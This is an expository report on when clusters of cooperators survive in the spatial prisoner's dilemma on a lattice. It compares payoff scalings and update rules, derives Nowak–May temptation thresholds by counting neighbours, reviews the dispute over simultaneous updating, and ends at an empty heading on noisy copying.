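# Cooperation thresholds in the spatial prisoner's dilemma: when clusters of cooperators survive on a lattice

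## The game, the lattice and the ways of measuring temptation

The spatial prisoner's dilemma is a model of how cooperation can last among players who copy whoever does well. Each player occupies one site on a grid, plays the prisoner's dilemma with its immediate neighbours, and sometimes adopts a neighbour's strategy. Martin Nowak and Robert May introduced the model in 1992, and biologists and physicists have since used it to study whether local contact alone can sustain cooperation when players don't remember past games or punish each other. Cooperators survive in clusters when defection yields only a slightly higher payoff than cooperation, but disappear when the payoff is much higher. Much of the work on the model tries to locate this threshold, which is sensitive to seemingly minor details.

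Szabó and Fáth recount in *Evolutionary games on graphs* that Albert Tucker made up the story of the prisoner's dilemma in 1950 to illustrate a kind of game that Melvin Dresher and Merrill Flood had studied at the RAND Corporation. Police hold two burglars separately and offer each the same deal. If one confesses and the other stays silent, the one who confesses goes free and the other serves three years. If both stay silent, they serve a year each on a minor charge, and if both confess, they serve two years each. Confessing takes a year off a burglar's sentence whatever the other does, yet both serve longer if they both confess than if they both stay silent.

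Staying silent counts as cooperating with the partner, and confessing counts as defecting. The four payoffs are R, the reward for mutual cooperation; P, the punishment for mutual defection; T, the temptation, which a defector earns from a cooperator; and S, the "sucker's payoff", which that cooperator receives. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. Many authors also require 2R > T + S, so that two players cannot do better than steady cooperation by taking turns exploiting each other.

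The donation game is a version of the prisoner's dilemma with simpler arithmetic. A cooperator incurs a cost c to give the other player a benefit b, with b larger than c, and a defector does nothing. Two cooperators earn b − c each, two defectors earn 0, and when the choices differ the defector earns b and the cooperator −c. Tucker's burglars are in this position, because staying silent adds one year to a burglar's own sentence and takes two years off the partner's.

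### Why cooperators vanish when everyone mixes

In the evolutionary version of the game, each player follows one of two strategies, always cooperate or always defect, without reasoning about the choice. Strategies that earn higher payoffs become more common. The baseline for comparison is a large "well-mixed" population, in which every pair of players is equally likely to meet.

Suppose a fraction x of the population cooperates. A cooperator meets another cooperator with probability x and a defector with probability 1 − x, so it earns on average

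x(b − c) + (1 − x)(−c) = xb − c.

A defector earns b from every cooperator it meets and nothing otherwise, which comes to xb. The defector is ahead by exactly c, however many cooperators there are. Hauert and Szabó (2005), in *Game theory and physics*, then let each strategy grow at a rate equal to its lead over the population's average payoff, x(b − c). For cooperators this gives

dx/dt = x[(xb − c) − x(b − c)] = −c x(1 − x),

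which is negative for every x between 0 and 1. Cooperators decline from any starting point, and the average payoff sinks with them towards 0. With b = 3 and c = 1, in a population split half and half, cooperators average 0.5 and defectors 1.5; once only a tenth still cooperate the figures are −0.7 and 0.3. Everyone is poorer and the gap has not moved.

The same thing happens with the four general payoffs. The cooperator's lead is then x(R − T) + (1 − x)(S − P), which is negative because R − T and S − P are both negative in any prisoner's dilemma. Szabó, Vukov and Szolnoki, in *Phase diagrams for an evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemma game on two-dimensional lattices*, derived the corresponding equation for players who sometimes mistakenly copy a partner earning less than they do. Cooperators still go extinct at every noise level, though more slowly when there is more noise.

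### Putting the players on a lattice

Each site of a square lattice holds one player, who plays the same few neighbours repeatedly. These are usually either the von Neumann neighbourhood, the four players directly above, below, left and right, or the Moore neighbourhood, which adds the four diagonal ones. The number of neighbours, called the degree k, is therefore 4 or 8. Modellers generally wrap the edges, so that the right-hand column borders the left-hand one and the top row borders the bottom. Every player then has a full set of neighbours.

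In each round a player plays the game with all its neighbours and adds up the payoffs. Players compare these totals when they decide whom to copy.

In the donation game, again with b = 3 and c = 1, consider players with four neighbours each and a straight front that separates cooperators from defectors. A cooperator at the front has three cooperating neighbours and pays the cost four times, so it earns 3 × 3 − 4 = 5. The defector facing it has one cooperating neighbour and earns 3. The cooperator now earns more because its gains from its cooperating neighbours outweigh its loss at the border. A lone cooperator among defectors earns −4 while each of its neighbours earns 3, so it will not last long.

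Clusters therefore matter, and so does their shape. On a one-dimensional line, where each player has two neighbours, a cooperator at the end of a block earns b − 2c and the defector next to it earns at least b. The defector earns more for any b and c, which Szabó and colleagues give as the reason cooperators die out in one dimension. In two dimensions, a cooperator at the border can have more than one cooperating neighbour. But corners and ragged edges expose cooperators to more defectors than a straight front does, so the calculation for a straight front is not enough to determine whether a population of clusters survives.

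In some models, every player also plays against itself. This self-interaction always helps cooperators, because a cooperator playing itself gets R and a defector gets only P. In *Evolutionary prisoner's dilemma game on a square lattice*, Szabó and Tőke set R to 1 and both P and S to 0, and let each player meet its four neighbours and itself. A cooperator surrounded by cooperators then earns 5, and a defector in the same spot earns 4T. Without self-interaction, the cooperator would earn 4 and the defector still 4T. Models with and without self-interaction are therefore different games, and their thresholds are not directly comparable.

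Perc, Jordan and colleagues (2017), in *Statistical physics of human cooperation*, concede that lattices look little like real social networks, but defend them as the simplest structure in which each player has a limited set of partners. Every site on a lattice also has the same number of neighbours, so the effects of the game are not mixed with those of well-connected individuals.

### Who copies whom

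The outcome depends on both the payoffs and the rule the modeller chooses for how players change strategy. Most results on thresholds come from models that use one of three such rules.

Under best-neighbour copying, each player looks at its neighbours and itself and adopts the strategy of whoever earned most. Nowak and May used this rule and updated all players simultaneously. Nothing in this process is random, so the starting pattern determines every later pattern. A player's next move depends on its neighbours' payoffs, which depend in turn on the strategies of their own neighbours. With the Moore neighbourhood, the move therefore depends on the strategies of a block of 25 players, as Alfaro and Sanjuán (2023) point out in *Hamming distance as a measure of spatial chaos in evolutionary games*.

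Noisy copying, also called the Fermi rule, works on one pair at a time. The simulation picks a player at random and then one of its neighbours at random. If the player has earned A and the neighbour B, the player adopts the neighbour's strategy with probability

W = 1 / (1 + exp[(A − B)/K]).

The parameter K is the noise, which can represent errors of judgement or chance variation in payoffs. Suppose the neighbour has earned 3 and the player 2. At K = 0.5, the probability that the player copies the neighbour is 1/(1 + exp(−2)), or about 88%. If the earnings were reversed, the player would still copy its worse-off neighbour about 12% of the time. With the original earnings, the player almost always copies the neighbour at K = 0.1, but does so only 52% of the time at K = 10. Simulations measure time in Monte Carlo steps. Each step contains as many of these single updates as there are players,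 so each player gets one chance to change on average.

K has the same units as the payoffs, so doubling every payoff has the same effect as halving K. A threshold measured under noisy copying therefore means little unless the noise level K and the size of the payoffs are both given.

In death-birth replacement, a rule from biology, a random player dies and its neighbours compete to fill the empty site, with chances proportional to their fitness. *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations* also describes the rule as social learning, in which a random individual reconsiders its strategy and adopts one of its neighbours' strategies with probability proportional to that strategy's success. Unlike in noisy copying, the individual's own payoff does not affect the choice.

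Fitness is usually a baseline plus a contribution from the game. *Evolution of cooperation in an epithelium* writes it as 1 + δ × payoff, where δ is the strength of selection. Suppose an empty site has two cooperating neighbours who earned 5 each and two defecting neighbours who earned 3 each. With δ = 1, the fitnesses are 6 and 4, and a cooperator fills the site with probability 12/20, or 60%. With δ = 0.01, they are 1.05 and 1.03, and the probability is about 50.5%. The limit of very small δ is called weak selection, where the game only slightly biases an otherwise random process. Theorists like this limit because it lets them derive exact conditions.

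Such choices can affect the outcome. Zukewich, Kurella and colleagues (2013), in *Consolidating Birth-Death and Death-Birth Processes in Structured Populations*, compared death-birth replacement with birth-death replacement, which reverses the order of the two steps, so that a player first reproduces in proportion to fitness and its offspring then replaces a random neighbour. Population structure can favour cooperation under death-birth replacement but never does under birth-death.

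Under all three rules, a player can only adopt a strategy that someone nearby already uses, so a strategy that has died out cannot return. Other models let players work out which option would give a higher payoff, or experiment at random, and in those a few cooperators can keep reappearing even in a well-mixed population. Extinction is therefore permanent only when strategies spread by copying or replacement without mutation.

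### Measuring how hard the dilemma is

The four payoffs can be reduced to two. Adding the same amount to all of them does not change any comparison between players with the same number of neighbours, and multiplying them all by the same positive number only changes the unit. R and P can therefore be fixed at 1 and 0, which leaves T and S. Most papers then reduce T and S to a single parameter, in different ways.

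The weak prisoner's dilemma sets S to 0 as well, so T alone measures the difficulty. Nowak and May used this game, and much of the lattice literature followed them. It is "weak" because a cooperator facing a defector earns 0, the same as it would by defecting, so the strict ordering P > S fails. Szabó and colleagues treat it as the limit of true dilemmas as S approaches 0 from below, and Szabó and Fáth report that a slightly negative S leaves the qualitative behaviour on the lattice unchanged.

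For the donation game, what counts is the ratio b/c. An alternative is the cost ratio u = c/(b − c), the cost of cooperating divided by its net benefit. Dividing all payoffs by b − c shows where it comes from:

R = 1, P = 0, T = 1 + u, S = −u.

With b = 3 and c = 1, u is 0.5, and a defector earns 1.5 times the payoff from mutual cooperation. The two measures carry the same information, since b/c = 1 + 1/u, but one falls as the other rises. Researchers still use the cost ratio, which *Exploration enhances cooperation in the multi-agent communication system* (2026) calls the dilemma strength.

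The letters b and r have different meanings in some of the original papers. Hauert and Szabó use r for the cost ratio, and papers in the Nowak–May tradition use b for the temptation. In this report, b is always the benefit in a donation game, and r is used only for the public goods game.

That game extends the dilemma to groups. Each of G players contributes either 1 or nothing to a common pool. The pool is multiplied by an enhancement factor r, and all G players share the result equally, whether or not they contributed. In the notation of Perc and colleagues, a player with N cooperators among its fellow members earns r(N + 1)/G − 1 by contributing and rN/G by not contributing. Contributing therefore changes a player's own payoff by r/G − 1, which is a loss whenever r is below G, but it benefits the group as a whole whenever r is above 1. In a group of five with r = 3 and two other contributors,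 a player earns 0.8 by contributing and 1.2 by free-riding. If all five contributed, each would earn 2.

For two players, the public goods game is exactly a donation game. This table lists what a player earns in each version, and its last column comes from putting G = 2 into the formulas.

| Outcome for the player | General | Weak dilemma | Donation game | Two-player public good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
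| Both cooperate | R | 1 | b − c | r − 1 |
| Cooperates against a defector | S | 0 | −c | r/2 − 1 |
| Defects against a cooperator | T | T | b | r/2 |
| Both defect | P | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Matching the last two columns row by row gives b = r/2 and c = 1 − r/2. The partner receives half of the enlarged contribution, and the contributor pays 1 and gets the other half back. The payoff for mutual cooperation agrees too, since r/2 − (1 − r/2) = r − 1. Therefore

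b/c = r/(2 − r) and u = (2 − r)/(2(r − 1)).

A dilemma needs a positive cost, which requires r < 2, because above 2 a player gains by contributing and has no temptation to defect. It also needs a benefit larger than the cost, which requires r > 1, because below 1 mutual contribution leaves both players worse off than if neither had contributed.

| r | b | c | b/c | u | T = 1 + u |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
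| 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 |
| 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 | 0.125 | 1.125 |

As r rises, u and T fall, so an upper limit on u for cooperators to survive is equivalent to a lower limit on r. In *Topology independent impact of noise on cooperation in spatial public goods games*, a study of group games, Szolnoki, Perc and Szabó (2009) plotted how the lowest r at which cooperators survive in pairwise games varies with noise. They recognised the curve's shape from the older plot of the highest temptation at which cooperators survive, turned upside down.

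Converting a whole curve requires converting the noise as well as the payoffs. Mutual cooperation gives a payoff of 1 on the u scale but r − 1 in the two-player public goods game. A noise of K = 0.1 in the public goods game therefore corresponds to 0.2 on the u scale at r = 1.5, and to 0.5 at r = 1.2. Varying r at fixed K also changes the noise on the u scale, so it is not equivalent to varying u at fixed K.

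Games in larger groups can also be converted to pairwise games, as long as the groups don't overlap. A contributor gives r/G to each of its G − 1 partners at a net cost of 1 − r/G. Dividing that cost equally among the partners gives a benefit-to-cost ratio of r(G − 1)/(G − r) for each pair, which is 6 when G = 5 and r = 3. On a lattice, however, groups do overlap. In the standard set-up, each player forms a group of five with its four neighbours, so it belongs to its own group and to the four centred on its neighbours. Its earnings then depend on players two steps away, whom it never meets in the pairwise game. No formula converts a threshold for that model into one for pairwise games with four neighbours.

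The weak dilemma does not convert either, for a different reason. Alfaro and Sanjuán split the difficulty of a game into two parts, T − R and P − S. The first is what a player gains by defecting against a cooperator, and the second is what a player saves by defecting against a defector. In the rescaled donation game both equal u. In the weak dilemma the first is T − 1 and the second is always 0. On a chart with these quantities as axes, donation games lie along the diagonal and weak dilemmas lie along the T − R axis. The two lines meet only at the origin, where there is no dilemma.

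At T = 1.1, a cooperator earns 0 from each defecting neighbour in the weak dilemma but loses 0.1 to each in the donation game. Cooperators on the edge of a cluster always have defecting neighbours, so the donation game is harsher at equal T. Subtracting 1 from a critical temptation in the weak dilemma therefore does not give the critical cost ratio.

### Two thresholds and three regimes

Szabó and Tőke varied the temptation T on a lattice with noisy copying and described three outcomes. Cooperators take over completely when T is low enough, and defectors do when it is high enough. In between, the two coexist indefinitely, and the number of cooperators falls as T rises.

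Two thresholds separate these regimes. The full-cooperation threshold is the value at which defectors switch between persisting and dying out, and the survival threshold is the value at which cooperators do. The full-cooperation threshold is the lower of the two on the T and u scales, but the higher on the r and b/c scales, where larger values favor cooperation.

In a well-mixed population, the threshold for cooperators to survive is also the threshold for them to take over. It lies at u = 0, or r = G in the public goods game, where contributing becomes in a player's own interest. A lattice can separate the two thresholds, allowing cooperators and defectors to coexist between them. The threshold for full cooperation can lie outside the dilemma. In some versions of the model, defectors die out only when T is below 1, where players no longer gain by exploiting a cooperator, so any real dilemma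 leads to either coexistence or full defection.

Cooperators and defectors cannot persist together forever on a finite lattice if players copy strategies without mutation. Chance eventually eliminates one strategy, which then cannot return. The time this takes grows so fast with the size of the lattice that coexistence on a large one lasts longer than anyone could simulate. Close to a threshold, one strategy is rare and its numbers fluctuate widely, so a small lattice can lose that strategy by chance, and the threshold then appears to be in the wrong place.

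The starting pattern can matter too. Best-neighbour copying often freezes into a fixed or blinking pattern, and the number of cooperators in it depends on how many there were at the start and where they were placed. Under noisy copying with random pairwise updates, the starting pattern has no lasting effect on a large lattice, and Szabó and Fáth report that the final share of cooperators is independent of the initial one.

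## Thresholds found by counting neighbours

Nowak and May's 1992 model is simple enough that its thresholds can be found with pencil and paper. It combines the weak prisoner's dilemma, eight neighbours per player and simultaneous best-neighbour copying. *Games on Grids* (Nowak and Sigmund, 1999) traces the approach to Robert Axelrod, who put players on a grid in his 1984 book and had each one copy its most successful neighbour. Axelrod's players met repeatedly and could retaliate against a defector, but cooperators survived in Nowak and May's model even without retaliation.

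Under this copying rule, T matters only through comparisons between payoffs. A cooperator earns 1 from each cooperating neighbour, which makes its total a whole number from 0 to 8. A defector earns T from each cooperating neighbour, so its total is a multiple of T, up to 8T. A small rise in T changes nothing unless some defector's total overtakes some cooperator's. That happens where nT = m, with m and n whole numbers no larger than 8. Ten such fractions lie between 1 and 2:

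8/7, 7/6, 6/5, 5/4, 4/3, 7/5, 3/2, 8/5, 5/3 and 7/4.

Between two successive fractions, every payoff comparison has the same result, so a given starting pattern evolves identically at T = 1.61 and T = 1.66. The textbook chapter *Spatial Games* (Nowak, 2006) lists these fractions and describes how small clusters behave when T lies between them. It also lists 9/5, which can arise only when players also play against themselves.

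### A block of nine cooperators

Suppose a 3 by 3 block of cooperators sits in a large population of defectors. Counting cooperating neighbours gives these earnings for the block and the ring of defectors around it:

```
 T   2T   3T   2T    T
2T    3    5    3   2T
3T    5    8    5   3T
2T    3    5    3   2T
 T   2T   3T   2T    T
```

The defector facing the middle of a side earns 3T, the most of any defector, and the highest-scoring cooperator next to it earns 5. When T is below 5/3, this defector therefore switches to cooperation and the block grows. The defectors on either side of it also switch, because they neighbour both it and that cooperator. The defector diagonally off a corner touches only the corner cooperator, which earns 3, and defectors that earn up to 2T, so it switches only when T is below 3/2. The block becomes a full 5 by 5 square when T is below 3/2, and a 5 by 5 square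 without its corners when T is between 3/2 and 5/3.

When T is between 5/3 and 8/3, the block does not change. No defector switches, and the outer cooperators keep cooperating because each touches the middle cooperator, which earns 8, and no defector earns that much until T reaches 8/3. Above 8/3, the eight outer cooperators defect in one step and the middle one defects in the next.

Smaller clusters are more fragile. A lone cooperator earns nothing and disappears at once. In a 2 by 2 block, each cooperator earns 3 and the best-placed defector earns 2T, so Nowak finds that the block grows when T is below 3/2 and vanishes when T is above 3/2.

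These fractions belong to the weak dilemma. For general payoffs, Nowak and Sigmund give the condition for cooperators to advance along a straight front as

5R + 3S > 3T + 5P,

because a cooperator at the front has five cooperating neighbours and three defecting ones, and the defector facing it has the reverse. The middle of a block's side is in the same position. Putting in the donation game's payoffs gives 5b − 8c > 3b, or b/c > 4. On the other scales that is u < 1/3 and T < 4/3, well below the 5/3 of the weak dilemma, where the three defecting neighbours cost the front cooperator nothing.

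### Why defectors never quite disappear

A lone defector among cooperators earns 8T, more than anyone else, so all eight neighbours copy it. The result is a 3 by 3 block of defectors in which the middle player earns nothing, the players on the sides earn 3T and those at the corners earn 5T. The cooperators around the block compare these totals with the 8 that cooperators one step further out are earning. Nowak works out four outcomes:

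- Below 6/5 the block shrinks back to a single defector and the cycle starts again.
- Between 6/5 and 7/5 it does the same, but passes through a cross of five defectors on the way.
- Between 7/5 and 8/5 it stands still.
- Above 8/5 it grows to a 5 by 5 square and keeps expanding.

Lines of defectors are harder to remove than blocks. In a straight line one site wide, each defector touches six cooperators and earns 6T, while the cooperators beside it earn 5. A defector in the line therefore doesn't switch at any T above 5/6, which includes every T in the dilemma. The cooperators beside the line don't switch either while T is below 4/3, because 6T is then less than the 8 earned by cooperators in the next row. Above 4/3 the line widens to three sites, its outer defectors then earn 3T against the 5 earned by the cooperators beside them, and the line narrows again. Nowak's simulations show this,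 with still lines at T = 1.10 and a network pulsating between one and three sites wide at T = 1.35.

Random starting patterns nearly always contain such a line, so this model has no threshold for full cooperation within the dilemma, however small the temptation.

### The window where both sides advance

A large square of defectors surrounded by cooperators grows at its corners while shrinking along its sides when T is between 8/5 and 5/3. A defector at a corner touches five cooperators and earns 5T, so the corner grows when 5T exceeds 8. A defector on a straight side earns 3T and the cooperator opposite earns 5, so the side shrinks when 3T is below 5.

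Nowak and May's best-known pictures come from the version with self-interaction, in which every cooperator earns 1 more and defectors earn nothing extra because P is 0. The comparisons become 5T against 9 at the corners and 3T against 6 along the sides, so the window moves to T between 9/5 and 2.

| Version | Cooperators advance along straight edges | Defectors advance at corners | Window |
|---|---|---|---|
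| Eight neighbours | 3T < 5 | 5T > 8 | 1.60 to 1.67 |
| Eight neighbours and self | 3T < 6 | 5T > 9 | 1.80 to 2.00 |

Inside the window the pattern never seems to settle. Clusters of cooperators expand until they run into each other, break up, and leave fragments that start new clusters, but the share of cooperators hardly changes. With self-interaction it stays close to 0.318 from most starting patterns, and Alfaro and Sanjuán have reproduced these shifting patterns on lattices as large as 999 by 999. Nowak reports a share of roughly 0.30 without self-interaction. A finite lattice has a finite number of possible patterns, so the sequence must eventually repeat, but this can take longer than the age of the universe.

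A single defector in a population of cooperators also produces constant change in this window, but the pattern is symmetrical and grows outwards. *Necessity and Chance* estimates the share of cooperators in very large patterns of this kind with an integral equal to 12 ln 2 − 8, or about 0.318. The calculation relies on the symmetry, so it does not explain why random starting patterns lead to the same share.

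Cooperators can also spread into a population of defectors. Nowak describes a "walker", a group of ten cooperators that moves across a region of defectors without growing, when the temptation payoff is between 3/2 and 5/3 and players do not interact with themselves. When two walkers collide, cooperation can spread rapidly in all directions.

Outside the window, the final share of cooperators depends heavily on the starting pattern. Cooperators generally dominate below the window and defectors above it.

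### Which clusters survive

In *Topological Traps in Evolutionary Games*, Segovia-Martin (2026) measured how often these clusters form by themselves. The simulations used a 100 by 100 lattice with wrapped edges, where each player interacted with eight neighbours but not with itself. Each run started with every player equally likely to cooperate or defect, and lasted 100 steps. For each value of T, Segovia-Martin averaged the final share of cooperators over 1,000 runs. A second set of simulations used a random graph, in which each of 10,000 players had eight partners drawn at random from the whole population.

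| T | Position among the fractions | Cooperators, lattice | Cooperators, random graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.55 | between 3/2 and 8/5 | 0.883 | 0.003 |
| 1.60 | exactly 8/5 | 0.430 | 0.002 |
| 1.65, 1.66 | between 8/5 and 5/3 | 0.209 | 0.003 |
| 1.67, 1.68, 1.70 | between 5/3 and 7/4 | 0.00022 | 0.004 |
| 1.75 | exactly 7/4 | 0.000064 | 0.004 |
| 1.80 to 1.95 | between 7/4 and 2 | 0.000047 | 0.004 |
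| 2.00 | exactly 2 | 0.0000078 | 0.00026 |

On the lattice, cooperation collapses at 5/3, where straight edges stop advancing. Above that value, every surviving cluster was a filled rectangle at least three sites on each side. Just above 5/3, about 77% of these were 3 by 3 blocks and 19% were 3 by 4.

On the random graph, cooperation fails at a much lower T. It stays near 0.92 up to T = 1.10, then drops to 0.50 at 1.20 and 0.19 at 1.45. A player's partners on such a graph are rarely partners of each other, so a cluster has no flat sides along which to grow. At high T, cooperation survives in stars, each made up of one cooperator and all eight of its partners. The hub earns 8 and each outer cooperator earns 1. An outer cooperator keeps cooperating because its hub earns more than the neighbouring defectors, who each get only T from the star. Those defectors touch only outer cooperators, who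 earn less than they do, so they don't switch either. The star stays the same size for any T between 1 and 8. Pairs of joined stars, with two hubs and fourteen outer cooperators, also survive.

A 3 by 3 block on the lattice also consists of one cooperator and all of its neighbours. Segovia-Martin suggests that cooperation can survive a high temptation under best-neighbour copying only if there is at least one cooperator whose neighbours all cooperate.

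### Is the collapse a matter of speed?

Segovia-Martin describes the collapse on the lattice as "kinetic rather than critical". On this account, blocks can still grow slowly when T is just below 5/3, but the irregular clusters that did most of the spreading at lower T have stopped expanding. The paper uses 5 − 3T, the difference in payoff between a cooperator on the side of a block and the defector facing it, as the speed at which the block's edge moves.

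Under best-neighbour copying, that quantity cannot be a speed, because a defector copies the highest earner whether the lead is 0.5 or 0.005. An edge that can advance therefore moves one site per step, and only the position of T among the fractions matters. The simulations support this. Between T = 1.65 and T = 1.66 the supposed speed falls from 0.05 to 0.02, yet the two sets of results agree to the last printed digit, including the variation between runs. Results also match among 1.67, 1.68 and 1.70, and among all the values from 1.80 to 1.95.

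The decline is also steeper than it looks, because T = 1.60 is a tie, where a defector with five cooperating neighbours earns exactly as much as a cooperator with eight. The share is 0.43 only at that value. It is 0.88 everywhere between 3/2 and 8/5, and 0.21 everywhere between 8/5 and 5/3. At another tie, T = 1.40, the share dips to 0.82, compared with 0.87 at 1.35 and 0.88 at 1.45. In *Robustness and fragility*, a chapter of a modelling textbook, Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Sandholm (2024) ask readers to reproduce an anomaly that Roca and colleagues had reported at T = 1.40.

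It is unclear whether 100 steps were enough. A block that gains one site on each side per step needs about 50 steps to span the lattice, so a cluster that formed early had time to spread. But Nowak found a cooperator share of about 0.30 between 8/5 and 5/3 on a lattice of the same size, while Segovia-Martin found only 0.21. The runs also differed widely, with a standard deviation of 0.14.

The average would be 0.21 and the standard deviation 0.14 if 70% of the runs had settled at 0.30 and the other 30% had lost all their cooperators early on. In that case, longer runs would not change the average, because extinct cooperators cannot return. If cooperators were instead still spreading in many runs at step 100, the average would rise towards 0.30 in longer runs. The published averages can't rule out this second explanation, but running the same simulations for 1,000 steps would probably show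 which is correct.

The argument about rare clusters is better supported. Above 5/3 a block can't grow, so the number of blocks at the end depends on how many formed in the first few steps. Stray cooperators nearby can destroy a block while it is forming, because they raise the earnings of the defectors at its edge. An average of 0.23 clusters per run survived between 5/3 and 7/4, and 0.05 between 7/4 and 2, so most runs ended with no cooperators. A lattice with ten times as many sites should contain about ten times as many blocks, and most runs on it would keep a few cooperators. The threshold for cooperators to spread is therefore 5/3, but an isolated block can survive up to 8/3.

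### Four neighbours

With four neighbours, a cooperator's total ranges from 0 to 4, and the only possible thresholds between 1 and 2 are 4/3 and 3/2. Schweitzer, Behera and Mühlenbein (2002), in *Evolution of Cooperation in a Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied this version without fixing S and P at 0. By comparing payoffs at the borders between cooperators and defectors, they divided the possible games into five regimes, each with its own final pattern. These range from defectors taking over completely to cooperators forming a majority in large domains. In between, cooperators are a minority, either in small domains that keep changing or in small clusters.

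The first few steps can be misleading. In one reported example with T = 3.5, R = 3, P = 0.5 and S = 0, on a 40 by 40 lattice that started with equal numbers of both strategies, cooperators quickly shrank to a few islands. The islands then grew until cooperators were the majority, and the pattern became almost still.

For Nowak and May's payoffs, a table in *Evolution of Cooperation in a Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma* lists large domains of cooperators for T between 1 and 1.33, followed by spatial chaos and then small clusters as T rises. Nowak gives the chaotic window as 4/3 to 3/2. Other layouts may not have this window. Nowak reports that cooperators and defectors coexist on a hexagonal lattice, where each player has six neighbours, but in more static patterns. He also reports that no game had yet produced chaos on an irregular grid.

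Aydogmus (2026), in *From Local Payoffs to Global Instabilities*, asked which local comparisons set the limits of the chaos. Aydogmus started two copies of a lattice that differed at only a few sites and tracked how many sites differed later. The copies become identical again if the system is ordered, but never do if it is chaotic. Aydogmus repeated this test across a wide range of T and S on 50 by 50 lattices, starting with 20%, 50% or 80% cooperators.

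Eight lines on the chart of T against S mark points where a cooperator and a defector at some local boundary earn the same. Three of them enclose the region of lasting chaos at all three starting shares. Two of these matter for the prisoner's dilemma:

- 3T = 4, where a defector with three cooperating neighbours draws level with a cooperator with four. Above this, defectors can break into the interior of a cluster.
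- 2T = 3 + S, where a defector with two cooperating neighbours draws level with a cooperator with three. Above this, the borders between cooperators and defectors lock into place.

In the weak dilemma S is 0, and the two lines give T = 4/3 and T = 3/2, the ends of Nowak's window. In the donation game T is 1 + u and S is −u, and both lines give u = 1/3. The window shrinks to a single point, so a donation game with four neighbours should have no lasting chaos.

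The value u = 1/3, or b/c = 4, is also the threshold for a square cluster of cooperators to grow at its corners. Hauert (2002), in *Effects of Space in 2×2 Games*, shows that with four neighbours the corners can grow if T < 2 + 2S. A cooperator at the corner has two cooperating neighbours and two defecting ones, so it earns 2 + 2S, while the defector next to it touches one cooperator and earns T. In the donation game the condition becomes 1 + u < 2 − 2u, or u < 1/3.

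Aydogmus also found that the response to a small disturbance does not always predict what happens later. In some games the difference between the two copies grows at first and then disappears as the lattice freezes. In others a tiny difference dies out but a larger one persists indefinitely. When 20% of players cooperate at the start, the second type includes the weak dilemma's entire window from 4/3 to 3/2. Tests on larger lattices, up to 200 by 200, and runs of up to 100,000 steps gave no sign that small lattices or short runs caused these results.

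### The dispute over simultaneous updating

All these results assume that players update simultaneously. In *Evolutionary Games and Computer Simulations* (1993), Huberman and Glance objected that natural social systems seldom have a clock that coordinates their members. They repeated one of Nowak and May's simulations on a 99 by 99 lattice, with self-interaction and a single defector in the centre. Simultaneous updating produced the familiar symmetrical carpet. When players updated one at a time in random order, everyone was defecting within about 100 generations. Any start with at least one defector also ended with everyone defecting.

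The neighbour counts suggest why defectors win when sites update one at a time. On a straight front with self-interaction and T = 1.85, a defector earns 3T = 5.55 and touches cooperators who earn 6, so it switches. If the whole row switches together, the front stays straight and moves forward one site. If only one defector switches, the new cooperator sticks out from the front. The defectors on either side now touch four cooperators and earn 4T = 7.4, while the best-paid cooperators next to the new one earn 7, so it copies the defectors and switches back. One-at-a-time updating therefore undoes the cooperators' advance whenever 4T exceeds 7, or T exceeds 7/4, which includes the whole window from 9/5 to 2, while defectors keep their advantage at the corners.

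When T is below 7/4, the gap fills in instead, because the neighbouring defectors earn less than 7 and switch to cooperation like the first one. Without self-interaction, the limit is 4T = 6, or T = 3/2.

Huberman and Glance considered one defence of simultaneous updating, that real players might respond to out-of-date information. When they let players update one at a time using old scores, cooperation survived, and longer delays led to more of it.

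Mukherji and colleagues raised a related objection in 1996, that players make mistakes. *Spatial chaos in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, an earlier chapter of the textbook by Izquierdo and colleagues, describes the three kinds of mistake that Mukherji's group studied. A player might choose between the strategies at random, fail to update, or switch to defection after the update rule had selected cooperation. According to Izquierdo and colleagues, cooperation at T = 1.85 disappears when as few as about 15% of the players fail to update at the same time as the rest.

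Nowak, Bonhoeffer and May replied in *Nature* with *Robustness of cooperation* (1996). They argued that the critics had picked a fragile part of the range and that cooperation is much more robust at lower T, an argument they had developed in two 1994 papers. The simulations in the textbook by Izquierdo and colleagues allow a direct check. They start from Nowak and May's version at T = 1.85, with self-interaction and an 81 by 81 lattice, and change one assumption at a time.

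| Change at T = 1.85 | Cooperators in the long run |
|---|---|
| None | about 32% |
| Players choose at random 4% of the time | about 15% |
| Players choose at random 5% of the time | about 3%, nearly all from the random choices |
| No self-interaction | none, apart from a few initial clusters |
| One-at-a-time updating | none |
| P = 0.1 in place of 0 | none, apart from a few initial clusters |

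Counting neighbours accounts for two more of these rows. Without self-interaction, T = 1.85 is above 5/3, so blocks can hold their size but cannot grow. With P = 0.1, a defector at a straight front earns an extra 0.1 from each of its five defecting neighbours and from itself. This raises its total from 5.55 to 6.15, above the cooperator's 6, and the front stops. Nowak and May's results do hold for a true prisoner's dilemma with a slightly positive P, as their defenders point out, but at this T the front advances only if P is below 0.075. By the same count, even the most stable clusters should fail at P = 0.575, where a front defector matches the 9 earned by a fully surrounded cooperator. In the simulations, no initial clusters survived at P = 0.58 or above.

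At T = 1.3, by contrast, cooperators grew from 25% of the population to more than half when Izquierdo and colleagues combined all the changes, with 5% random choices, no self-interaction, one-at-a-time updating and P = 0.1. The critics are therefore right about the window from 9/5 to 2, which contains the most striking patterns and the constant share of 0.318. But the survival of cooperators doesn't generally depend on simultaneous updating, as Nowak, Bonhoeffer and May argued.

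One-at-a-time updating can even favour cooperators when chance affects who wins a site. Nowak and Sigmund describe a version in which each player in a neighbourhood takes over a site with probability proportional to its score raised to a power m. A very large m reproduces best-neighbour copying. At m = 1, where the probability is proportional to the score itself, cooperators survived over a wider range of T with one-at-a-time updating than with simultaneous updating. But both ranges were small, because a player inside a cluster of cooperators gains less from its high score when lower scorers can also win. In some cases cooperators died out even though they earned more on average than defectors, because only scores near the border between the two groups affected who replaced whom.

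Hauert compared synchronous and asynchronous updating over a broad range of T and S, with both four and eight neighbours, and found little difference overall. This doesn't conflict with Huberman and Glance's result, because Hauert varied T in steps of 0.2, too coarse to resolve a window as narrow as theirs. Hauert found that randomness in choosing whom to copy mattered more. Cooperators survived in a small part of the prisoner's dilemma region when players copied their best-scoring neighbour, but hardly at all when players copied neighbours in proportion to their scores.

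## Simulations with noisy copying

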